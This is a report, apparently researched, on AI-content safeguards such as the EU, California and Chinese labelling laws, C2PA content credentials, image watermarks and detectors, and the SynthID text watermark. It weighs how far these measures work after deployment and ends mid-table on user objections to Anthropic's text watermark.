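# Announced AI safeguards and their measured effect after deployment

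## What was promised, and what would count as working

An AI safeguard is a measure that a company or government says will reduce a harm from artificial intelligence. Some safeguards are technical. A watermark is a signal inside an image, recording or text that marks it as AI-generated, and content credentials are cryptographically signed metadata that record a file's origin and edits. Others are rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a provider's system, and a disclosure law requires a company to publish information or notify people. Since 2023, the largest AI companies, the main social media platforms and authorities in China, the European Union and California have announced safeguards of all these kinds. Many of them target deepfakes, which are generated or manipulated images, recordings or videos that resemble real people, things or events and falsely appear authentic.

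To find out whether a safeguard has any effect, someone independent has to test it after release, on the systems and platforms people actually use. Such a test is a post-deployment effectiveness audit, and it needs a clear statement of what the company or government promised.

### The promises by date

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. One was to develop watermarking or similar mechanisms so that users can tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated.
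- 6 February 2024: Meta said it would label images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it detected industry-standard signals of AI generation. YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic synthetic content in March, and in May TikTok said it would read content credentials on uploads and label them automatically.
- 16 February 2024: Twenty technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections.
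- 1 September 2025: China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect.
- 2 August 2026: Article 50 of the EU AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act both began to apply.

The early entries are pledges that nobody could enforce, and the White House commitment on watermarking had no deadline. The later ones are law.

China's measures were the first of the laws and cover the most steps between generator and viewer. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear where the content might mislead the public, and an implicit label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no metadata but the uploader declares AI use, they must tell viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If they detect only traces of generation, they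 must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and no one may maliciously delete or forge the labels.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European law divides obligations between providers, who put AI systems on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use those systems professionally. In the text in force, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, paragraph 2 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The marking technique must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the state of the art. Article 50 sets no numerical threshold for any of these qualities, such as the share of marks that must survive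 a screenshot.

The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. The European Commission's FAQ *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also excludes source code, very short strings and purely machine-to-machine output.

Deployers have a separate duty under paragraph 4 to tell people clearly that a deepfake is artificial, at the latest when they first encounter it. Viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without a special tool, so a provider's hidden mark is not enough. For works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, deployers must still disclose, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

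To count as a deepfake, content must meet three tests. It must closely resemble its subject; the subject must exist, or be something that plausibly could exist or have existed; and the content must falsely appear authentic to the audience it is likely to reach. Special effects in a film normally fail the last test, since the audience does not expect them to be real.

The exclusion for personal use is large. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and spreads it on social media, and who is therefore not a deployer. The exclusion no longer applies if the person regularly earns money from the activity or does it as part of a trade. The private user's image should still carry the generator's hidden mark, but Article 50 does not require the user to add a visible label.

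A separate paragraph covers chatbots and requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidelines apply the same idea to AI agents. According to a comparison table in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), an agent must disclose that it is artificial and which person it acts for.

The law's staggered deadlines complicate any early verdict on it. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the transparency duties began. Systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Newer systems and deployers had no grace period, though deployers do not have to label content from before 2 August. A tester who found unmarked images from an older generator in October 2026 would therefore have found a gap in protection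 but not a breach of paragraph 2.

Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office covers systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower channel, and warned that enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources. By 19 August, *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, described the AI Office as already active in enforcing the Act, but it was referring to the Act as a whole rather than to labels.

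Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, has one section on marking and detection for providers and one on visible labelling for deployers, with an optional EU icon. It adds no duties beyond those in the Act. Signatories gain predictability because regulators will concentrate on whether they adhere to the code. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

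By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission's (2026) list. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers', so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but xAI, TikTok and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list. The signatories also include a Greek betting site, the National Bank of Romania and many small consultancies, so their number is a poor guide to how much of the world's AI-generated imagery the code covers.

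### The California AI Transparency Act

California's legislature passed its act in 2024, amended it in 2025 and rewrote much of it eight weeks after it began to apply. The version that took effect on 2 August 2026 covered generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers had to offer a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio file, and let users add a visible label.

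The governor signed Senate Bill 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the bill removed the act's million-user threshold, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. The bill also removed the visible-label option but kept the hidden disclosure.

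The enacted text, hosted by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), requires the hidden disclosure to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and follow widely recognised industry standards, all to the extent technically feasible. Minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and colour changes do not trigger the duty. Unlike Article 50, the California act does not require a mark on text.

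The detection tool has become a "disclosure verification tool". It must be free, accept an uploaded file or a link, and report any provenance data (the content's origin and editing history) it finds. Providers may send users to a qualifying third-party tool instead of building their own.

*SB 1000* (2026), the June analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes Senator Josh Becker's reason for dropping the transparency law's visible label. Becker, the bill's author, argued that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic", whether or not it is. Becker also conceded that some marking methods could not yet withstand file compression, added noise or deliberate spoofing. The objection to visible labels has force when many fakes go unlabelled, but removing the option also leaves viewers dependent on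 somebody else to read the hidden mark and show it to them.

Platforms' duties under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) have not begun. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect standard-compliant provenance data, show users that it exists and let them inspect it. They must also not knowingly strip it, as far as technically feasible. Sites that host generative models for download must stop knowingly offering any that omit the required disclosures. Duties for makers of cameras and phones begin in 2028. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, also lists a prohibition on deleting digital watermarks among the laws signed on 30 September.

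The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that ignored a duty for a full year would owe about $1.8 million. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. Under SB 1000, a suit filed before 30 September cannot continue if the conduct would be lawful under the new text, which now permits providers not to offer visible labels.

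### Adoption, compliance and effectiveness

Saying that a safeguard "works" can mean different things. Adoption means that the safeguard is in place, for example because a company has signed a code or switched on a watermark. Compliance means that the safeguard meets its own rule. Effectiveness means that it changes the outcome it was meant to change, and measuring this requires a comparison with what would have happened without the safeguard (the counterfactual).

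California's verification tool shows how much these can differ. If every provider in the state put one online, adoption would be complete. If each tool were also free, accepted files and links, and correctly recognised its own provider's output, compliance would be complete too. But the act requires the tool to assess only whether the provider's own system made the content, as TechInformed pointed out when the act took effect.

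A voter who sees a fabricated video of a candidate can benefit from detection tools only if they suspect the video, know that such tools exist, and guess which company's system made it. With twenty providers, there might be twenty tools to try. A negative result from one provides almost no information, because another company's system may have made the video or the mark may have been lost before the video reached the voter. If almost nobody runs these checks, the tools could meet every legal requirement without reducing the number of deceived voters.

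Compliance still matters, because platforms can't read a hidden mark that a provider never applied. But compliance alone doesn't show that the rules have achieved their aims. SB 1000's findings include the aims of combating disinformation and preventing fraud and extortion, and the Commission wants Article 50 to reduce deception and manipulation. The measurements that the rules call for don't cover these outcomes. European regulators will monitor adherence to the code. California requires providers to collect user feedback on how well their verification tools perform, but the feedback goes to the provider and comes only from people who found the tool.

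In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 US and EU policy documents from 2022 to the start of 2025, including 36 rejected bills and 7 enacted laws. They conclude that every available technique has important technical limits, and that independent assessment can be critical to ensuring that the solutions governments adopt are effective and secure. They add that governments may need to act to start such assessment.

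### From a marked file to an informed viewer

For labels, the distance between compliance and effectiveness is possible to write down. Take an AI-generated image that somebody posts on a social media platform, and suppose that the platform labels it by reading a hidden mark. Five things have to go right before a viewer learns what the image is:

- *m* is the share of AI-generated images that carry a mark when they leave the generator.
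- *s* is the share of those whose mark is still there after sharing, with its uploads, compression and screenshots.
- *d* is the share of the surviving marked images that the platform labels.
- *v* is the share of those labels that appear in plain view, rather than behind a menu or in a description nobody opens.
- *n* is the share of viewers shown a visible label who notice it and understand it.

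Each share is conditional on the step before, so the chance that a viewer is informed is their product:

*m* × *s* × *d* × *v* × *n*

In a hypothetical example, generators mark 80% of images, 70% of the marks survive, the platform labels 60% of the images that arrive marked, 80% of the labels are visible, and 40% of viewers notice and understand them. Multiplying these rates (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4) gives about 0.11, so roughly one viewer in nine is informed, even though four of the five steps succeed more often than not.

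Improving the step that is easiest to regulate may have little effect. If every generator in the example marked every image, the share of viewers informed would rise only from 11% to 13%. If the first four steps all worked perfectly, it would reach only 40%, because most viewers would still miss or misread the label. Even if each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, only 59% of viewers would be informed.

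The laws cover the steps unevenly.

| Step | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at generation (*m*) | Providers; older systems only since 2 December 2026 | Providers, for images, video and audio | Providers |
| Still marked after sharing (*s*) | Mark must be robust where feasible | Mark must be very hard to remove; no knowing stripping by large platforms from 2027 | No malicious removal |
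| Labelled by the platform (*d*) | No duty on platforms as such | Large platforms, from 2027 | Platforms |
| Labelled visibly (*v*) | Deployers, for deepfakes; private users exempt | Conspicuous platform notice, from 2027 | Providers and platforms |
| Noticed and understood (*n*) | Disclosure must be clear, but with no comprehension target | No comprehension target | No comprehension target |

Deployers can bypass the platform by putting a visible label in the image itself, and uploaders can do so by ticking a box to declare AI use. An auditor has to count these routes separately, or the formula will understate how many people are informed.

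The product of the five shares may also be too high for harmful images, which is more worrying. The shares are averages across all images, but someone who wants to deceive can pick a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting. For that person's images, *m* or *s* may be close to zero, which would bring the product close to zero too, even if the chain works well on holiday pictures and advertisements.

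A label can inform viewers without preventing harm. Some viewers would have spotted the fake without help, and others will read the label and still believe or share the fake. In the invented example, 1,000 views produce about 108 informed viewers. If half of those would otherwise have been deceived, and half of that group change their behaviour because of the label, the safeguard changes the outcome in about 27 of the 1,000 views. Senator Josh Becker concedes in his launch statement, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), that transparency "alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud" (the statute's effective date is August 2).

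Labeling AI-generated content barely helps with some harms. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes deepfake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students that circulated at a California middle school in February 2024. Classmates who knew the images were fake could still share them, so a label would have done little for the students depicted. The same analysis describes a fraud in Hong Kong in which a company lost $25.6 million after a video call where everyone except the victim was a deepfake. Because the call was live, there was no social media post for a platform to label.

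## Content credentials and image watermarks at the point of creation

An AI image generator can add a content credential to the file's metadata, an invisible watermark to the pixels, or both as it produces an image. Whether generators do this determines *m*, the share of images that start out marked. The durability of the marks largely determines *s*, the share still marked after sharing.

### How a content credential works

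Content credentials follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The core of a credential is the manifest, a block of signed data inside the file. When a generator produces a picture, its software builds the manifest in four steps.

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, for example that a particular AI model generated it at a particular time.
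2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the manifest. A hash is a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone changes the picture even slightly, so it ties the assertions to this one picture.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
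4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the company.

To check the credential, a website or app looks for the manifest and tests the signature. It then looks up the signer on a trust list of approved signers, recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If someone has altered the picture or the assertions, the check fails. Editing programs that support the standard can add signed manifests, so a file can carry a record of its edits.

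*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes how a credential reaches a viewer. An online service signs an image as the output of its model, and a user posts it on a social network. The network recognises the service's public key, confirms that the file is intact and shows a note that the image is AI-generated. For this to work, the generator has to sign the image, the network has to keep and read the metadata, and both have to rely on the same list of trusted signers.

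### What a credential proves

A valid credential proves that the named signer signed the manifest and that nobody has changed the picture or the assertions since. The assertions may still be false because, as Fritz points out, the standard does not require anyone to verify them.

Even accurate assertions in a content credential describe only how the file was made. A photograph with accurate credentials can show a staged scene, and someone can post a genuine photograph of one war with a caption about another. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes in its review of image-generation risks that the event and the caption still need independent corroboration.

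How reliable the assertions are also depends on where they are signed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, compares signing in data centres with signing on personal devices. In a data centre, the provider controls the software and guards the keys. The owner of a personal computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the assertions, so a manifest from that computer can pass every check and still be false. Phones are safer because their operating systems can detect such tampering. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can reflect how secure the signing environment was, but at the time of the study C2PA had no guidance on how to show this to viewers.

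An accurate credential can also mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real news photograph, the credential will correctly record the use of AI. A platform that shows this record only as "AI-generated" will discredit a real picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edit occurred and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

A missing credential doesn't show whether a picture is AI-generated, because the picture may come from an ordinary camera, from a generator that adds no credentials, or from a generator whose credential has since disappeared. A checker could treat a missing credential as suspicious only if nearly all content, including real photographs, carried one. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), such wide coverage is realistic only in a fairly centralised environment without adversaries. Young and colleagues worry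 that as credentials spread, people may start to doubt genuine footage that has none, such as a bystander's recording of a human rights abuse.

News agencies and photographers have good reason to keep a credential that someone trying to deceive would remove, so supporters of the standard increasingly emphasize authenticating real media. Young and colleagues write that "certifying reality itself" must be "a priority", and they list recent cameras and phones from Canon, Google, Leica and Nikon that sign pictures as they take them. Nobody can practically forge a signature without the private key, and the credential does not affect image quality.

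Critics mostly accept the cryptography but object to the design around it. Fritz reports that certificates can be expensive, that the specification tolerates expired and even revoked ones, and that some checks reveal to a company's server who is examining which picture. A manifest often exceeds 10 kilobytes, which gives image hosts a reason to delete it. In 2025, C2PA launched a conformance programme that addresses some of these objections by certifying products and certificate authorities and governing the revocation of certificates. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specifications, still calls the signals only a "useful partial step" towards judging whether an image is real.

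### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark remains in the picture when the metadata is gone. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses on all its AI-generated imagery. An encoder adds a pattern to the finished picture by changing its pixels very slightly, and a matching decoder later looks for that pattern without access to the original. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any generator. Other schemes add the watermark during generation. Stable Signature, for example, adjusts the last stage of an image model so that every picture the model produces contains the same string of bits.

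The pattern can also hold a small amount of data, such as a code for the model that made the picture or a pointer to a stored credential. Designers have to balance invisibility, durability and data capacity, because a stronger pattern survives more editing and can hold more data but is easier to see. Google relies heavily on human raters to judge visibility, because Gowal and colleagues found automatic quality measures unreliable. By October 2025 the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. That figure measures adoption but doesn't show how many of the marks anyone later read.

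The decoder outputs a score, so the operator has to choose a threshold above which a picture counts as marked. Lowering the threshold reduces missed marks but produces more false alarms, in which unmarked pictures count as marked.

Suppose a platform scans a million images, 50,000 of them watermarked. At one threshold, the detector catches 95% of the watermarked images and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so 9,500 of its 57,000 flags are wrong, or one in six. At a stricter threshold, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Only 950 of its 45,950 flags are then wrong, about one in 48, but it misses 5,000 watermarked images instead of 2,500. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at the 0.1% false-positive rate. They report that a version of SynthID offered to partners survived common image changes better than the published alternatives, though Google was testing its own product.

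### When the false-alarm rate is wrong

These calculations assume that the operator knows the false-alarm rate. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the real rate can be far above the advertised one. A secret key determines the watermark's pattern. Designers often guarantee the false-alarm rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a provider picks one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never cause a false alarm and the other 10% cause false alarms on one in ten unmarked pictures, the average rate is 1%, but a provider using one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%.

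The researchers tried 1,000 keys on published watermarks, including three for images, which they tested on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages. Many keys far exceeded the advertised 1%. The worst cases they illustrate, including some from tests of Stable Signature on the screenshots, are above 40%. They did not test Google's image watermark.

Their remedy is a much stricter threshold. If the average false-alarm rate over all keys is at most *t*, then the share of keys with a rate above *a* is at most *t*/*a* (Markov's inequality). A designer who wants no more than a share *δ* of keys to exceed *a* should therefore set *t* = *a* × *δ*. To keep the overall risk at 1%, the designer can split it equally, with *a* and *δ* both at 0.5%. The threshold is then 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or one in 40,000 instead of one in 100. Dao and colleagues found that most watermarks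 lose only a small share of correct detections at the stricter threshold. The remedy does not work for detectors that set their threshold from a sample of unmarked content, because the guarantee fails when real content differs from the sample.

*Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) found smaller errors of the same sort. Seven research watermarks with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% had measured rates of 0.8% to 3.4% on 500 further images. On the million-image platform above, a rate of 3.4% would mean 32,300 false flags.

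Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Flagged?*, found no published test of whether image watermark detection varies with the people or visual traditions in a picture. Their reasons to expect a difference are indirect. For example, compression harms face recognition more for people with darker skin. Existing benchmarks report only overall results, so they can't rule out a difference.

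Ordinary processing often drops the metadata that holds content credentials, and it can weaken a watermark until the decoder no longer finds it. People can remove either one on purpose. Young and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers, such as states, to defeat even the best current versions, and they conclude that California's goal of near-permanent marks is not technically feasible. Attackers can also add a forged watermark to a real photograph to make it look synthetic.

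### How many generators mark their images

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, surveyed 50 image-generation systems before the European and Californian duties began. They found ten of the systems, each from a company that runs its own models, through Google results for "AI image generation". They took another 30 from the top results in Google and Apple's App Store, and the last ten from popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They requested at least two images from each system, one of "A PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation and any available code, inspected the metadata and ran the public watermark detectors.

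They found a machine-readable mark in 19 systems (38%) and a visible one in nine (18%).

| Type of system | Systems | Machine-readable mark | Visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model and app | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App using another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that does not name its model | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Both totals include systems that did not always mark their images. Five of the 19 systems marked only some images, leaving 14 (28%) that marked consistently. Five of the nine systems with visible marks let the user avoid the mark, in some cases by paying for a subscription, so only four (8%) always added one. An earlier version of the survey, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), has counts of 18 and eight because it used a partly different sample.

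Most of the machine-readable marks were also weak. Twelve systems used metadata, and only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight used an invisible watermark. Developers' marks often failed to carry over to apps built on their models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply watermarking code with some of their models, but many apps that use those models produced images with no detectable watermark.

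The 38% cannot be used as *m* because it is a share of systems, while *m* is a share of images. The survey gives an obscure phone app the same weight as ChatGPT. Since eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, the share of marked images may well have been higher than 38%. But the survey could not count images that people make with models on their own computers. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed watermarks that had no public detector.

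Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since the laws took effect, but newer evidence on individual companies suggests that the largest have added marks. ChatGPT's images had only a C2PA credential in the survey, but OpenAI has since added Google's SynthID watermark, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance combines credentials with watermarks. The survey found only unsigned metadata at Midjourney and xAI, neither of which has signed the EU's code of practice. It is unknown how much has changed among the small apps, where most of the gaps were.

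### Public detection tools

A hidden watermark is useful to the public only if somebody can read it. Starting in late 2025, Google built its detector into the Gemini chatbot, the Chrome browser and Google Search, and OpenAI, Meta and TikTok released public detectors in 2026. EBU reports that each detector covers only its own company's output, even those from Google and OpenAI, which now share a watermarking technology. When EBU reviewed it, OpenAI's tool did not accept video or recognise images made before the company adopted the watermark. In July, Reuters found that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

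In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS published a census of these tools. They chose 13 providers with enough traffic to meet California's original threshold of a million monthly users. These were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral and TikTok, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. The testers found no dedicated public detector for seven of the 13. They ran 243 tests, and only one detector correctly identified all the images from its own company's generator.

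The detailed results are behind a paywall. The free summary does not identify the seven providers or the successful detector. It does not specify how the 243 tests were divided between tools and types of media, or whether the testers edited the images first. It omits error rates, so a tool that missed one image cannot be distinguished from one that missed most of them. It does not mention false alarms either, so readers cannot tell whether the detector that recognised all of its own company's images also flagged other pictures.

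Indicator described the seven missing detectors as an apparent breach of current law. Some of those providers may comply today without building their own detector, because California's September amendment lets them send users to a qualifying third-party tool.

Anyone trying to remove a watermark can use a public detector to check whether they have succeeded. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as multiple watermarks or keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. The laws require both public detectors and marks that are hard to remove, and meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

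### Combining credentials, watermarks and fingerprints

Microsoft published the study by Young and colleagues in February 2026. The company co-founded C2PA, which gives its criticisms of the standard some credibility. The study examines how far credentials, watermarks and fingerprints can support one another. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file. A company calculates a "soft" hash, which stays nearly the same after small changes to the picture, and stores it in a database. It can then search the database for close matches. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so matches need human review.

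The researchers assumed favourable conditions, in which the provider generates and signs the image in a secure data centre, uses all three methods and keeps a copy of each manifest. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors, and rated their confidence in each. The ratings follow a simple pattern when grouped by what the checker finds.

| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
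|---|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file | 16 | High |
| No valid manifest in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | 4 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash does not match | 10 | Low |
| No usable watermark, but a fingerprint match | 18 | Lowest |
| No usable watermark or fingerprint | 12 | Provenance cannot be asserted |

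Twenty of the 60 possible combinations earn high confidence, but some combinations are much more common than others, so this does not mean that the methods work a third of the time. According to the study, most files will likely fall into the no-confidence group until credentials become more widespread.

All 20 reliable combinations require an exact match between the picture and the hash in a manifest. Fingerprints contribute to none of them. A watermark contributes only if the file has lost its manifest and the picture is unchanged. If the picture is compressed or resized, the hash no longer matches and confidence drops to low, even if the watermark is still readable.

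Such a strict standard makes sense for confirming that a photograph is exactly the one a news agency signed, but a looser one is enough for warning viewers about AI-generated images. A SynthID watermark in a compressed copy is still good evidence that an AI system made or edited the picture. Young and colleagues nevertheless recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because small edits can change a picture's meaning and attackers can forge watermarks. A tool that showed only those results would mislead fewer people, but it would also show no result for many AI-generated images it could have identified.

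Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not take part in the study, supports the approach. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, he said that if the whole industry adopted it, deceiving the public would be "significantly harder", although skilled individuals and governments could still get around it. But Microsoft has not committed to following its own recommendations across its products.

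The study also describes an internal analysis in which Microsoft staff estimated how much each method would reduce harm from 14 types of risk, including harassment, blackmail, disinformation and phishing. They expected combinations of methods to work better than any single one. For some risks, they expected little benefit from any of the three. The published study does not list those risks, and the estimates are predictions that are not based on measurements from real use.

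## Text watermarks and claims that outsiders cannot check

Text is harder to mark than images because copying and pasting it leaves any metadata behind, and it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. A language model can still mark text through its choice of words. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026).

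Only the company has the secret key needed to read the watermark. Everyone else has to trust the company's account or find an indirect way to test the watermark.

### How SynthID-Text works

The best-documented text watermark in commercial use is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Google has used it in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for its Claude models.

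A language model normally calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. SynthID-Text replaces this draw with a tournament.

1. The software combines the secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a seed. The seed looks random, but anyone with the key can calculate it again later.
2. From the seed, it gives every possible token a score of 0 or 1, called a g-value. Each round of the tournament has its own g-values.
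3. It draws candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter many times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher g-value advances, and chance settles ties.
5. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running a tournament that long would take more than a billion candidates for each token, but software can calculate its effect on the token probabilities directly. According to *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), each round changes a token's probability from *p* to *p* × (1 + *g* − *r*), where *g* is the token's g-value and *r* is the combined probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1.

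Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and the model gives "salty" a probability of 50%, "hot" 30% and "thin" 20%. In the first round, "hot" has a g-value of 1 and the others have 0, so *r* is 0.3. The probability of "hot" rises to 0.3 × 1.7 = 51%, while "salty" falls to 35% and "thin" to 14%. After four different tokens, the g-values might raise the probability of "salty" instead. Averaged over all seeds, each word keeps its original probability. Dathathri and colleagues call this version "non-distortionary".

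The detector recalculates the g-values for each token in a passage and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, because a g-value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In marked text, the average depends on how often the tournament had a real choice. If both candidates in a pair are the same word, the winner's g-value averages 0.5. If they are different words, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so the average is 0.75. With *C* as the probability that two draws produce the same word, the first-round average is:

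1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4

*C* is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the soup, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, which gives an average of 0.655. In computer code, the most likely next token might have a probability of 98%, with a single alternative at 2%, so *C* is about 0.96 and the average is only 0.51.

A small difference is easier to detect in a longer passage, because random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the length. The table shows how often a detector would recognise marked text if the choice at every token were the same as in these examples. The figures are for one round and a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages.

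| Length in tokens | Average needed to flag | Choices like the soup: detected | Choices like the code: detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.73 | about 20% | about 1% |
| 100 | 0.62 | about 80% | about 2% |
| 400 | 0.56 | nearly 100% | about 3% |

The signal in the code is about 16 times weaker, so the detector would need about 250 times as much text for the same confidence. Each extra round adds evidence, but less than the round before. A watermark is also harder to detect in real prose than in the soup example, because real prose contains many words that the model predicts with near certainty.

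Editing weakens the signal quickly. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores keep their signal. Delbianco and colleagues simulated this with a one-round watermark and a detector that could return "inconclusive". The detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked texts of 200 tokens and 90% of those of 3,200 tokens. In that simulation, the length at which the code of practice requires a watermark was far too short for the detector to find one dependably after light editing.

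### Google's comparison of 20 million responses

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested whether it made Gemini's answers worse. Google sent a random fraction of live queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could rate each response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. As a share of all ratings, thumbs-up ratings were 0.01% higher and thumbs-down ratings 0.02% lower for the watermarked model. Neither difference was statistically significant.

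Random assignment makes this a strong design, because the unmarked responses show what would have happened without the watermark. But the ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and a user can approve of an answer that contains an error. An average over all conversations could also hide lower quality in one kind of task, such as programming. Google ran the test itself and published only the overall results. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that nobody outside the company could validate those results.

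Google did publish the data from a smaller study, in which human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. Gemma 7B, one of Google's openly available models, wrote the answers. The raters had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

Both studies are good evidence that this watermark does little harm to ordinary answers, but neither measured whether it helped anyone learn that a text came from Gemini.

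### Anthropic's watermark and the reaction to it

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed on its support pages that Claude models released after 2 August would watermark all the text they generate, and that users could not turn this off. Google had done much the same two years earlier, with far less public attention. Within days of Anthropic's disclosure, thousands of people joined the online discussion, and the business press reported that some users were cancelling their subscriptions.

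Anthropic responded on 14 August with a longer explanation, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company said it had added the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. The watermark would apply worldwide because Anthropic did not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Anthropic also said that readers would not be able to see the watermark, and that it added no hidden characters and used no extra tokens. The company's other assurances responded to users' main objections, which Nemecek and colleagues reduce to four.

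| Users' objection | Anthropic's assurance |
|---|---|
| The watermark makes the output worse, especially code | It has no practical impact on quality or content |
| It secretly encodes who the user is | It carries no identifying information and nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat |
| It is easy to remove and therefore useless | Light editing probably won't remove it completely |
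| It is impossible to remove | A complete rewrite will remove it |

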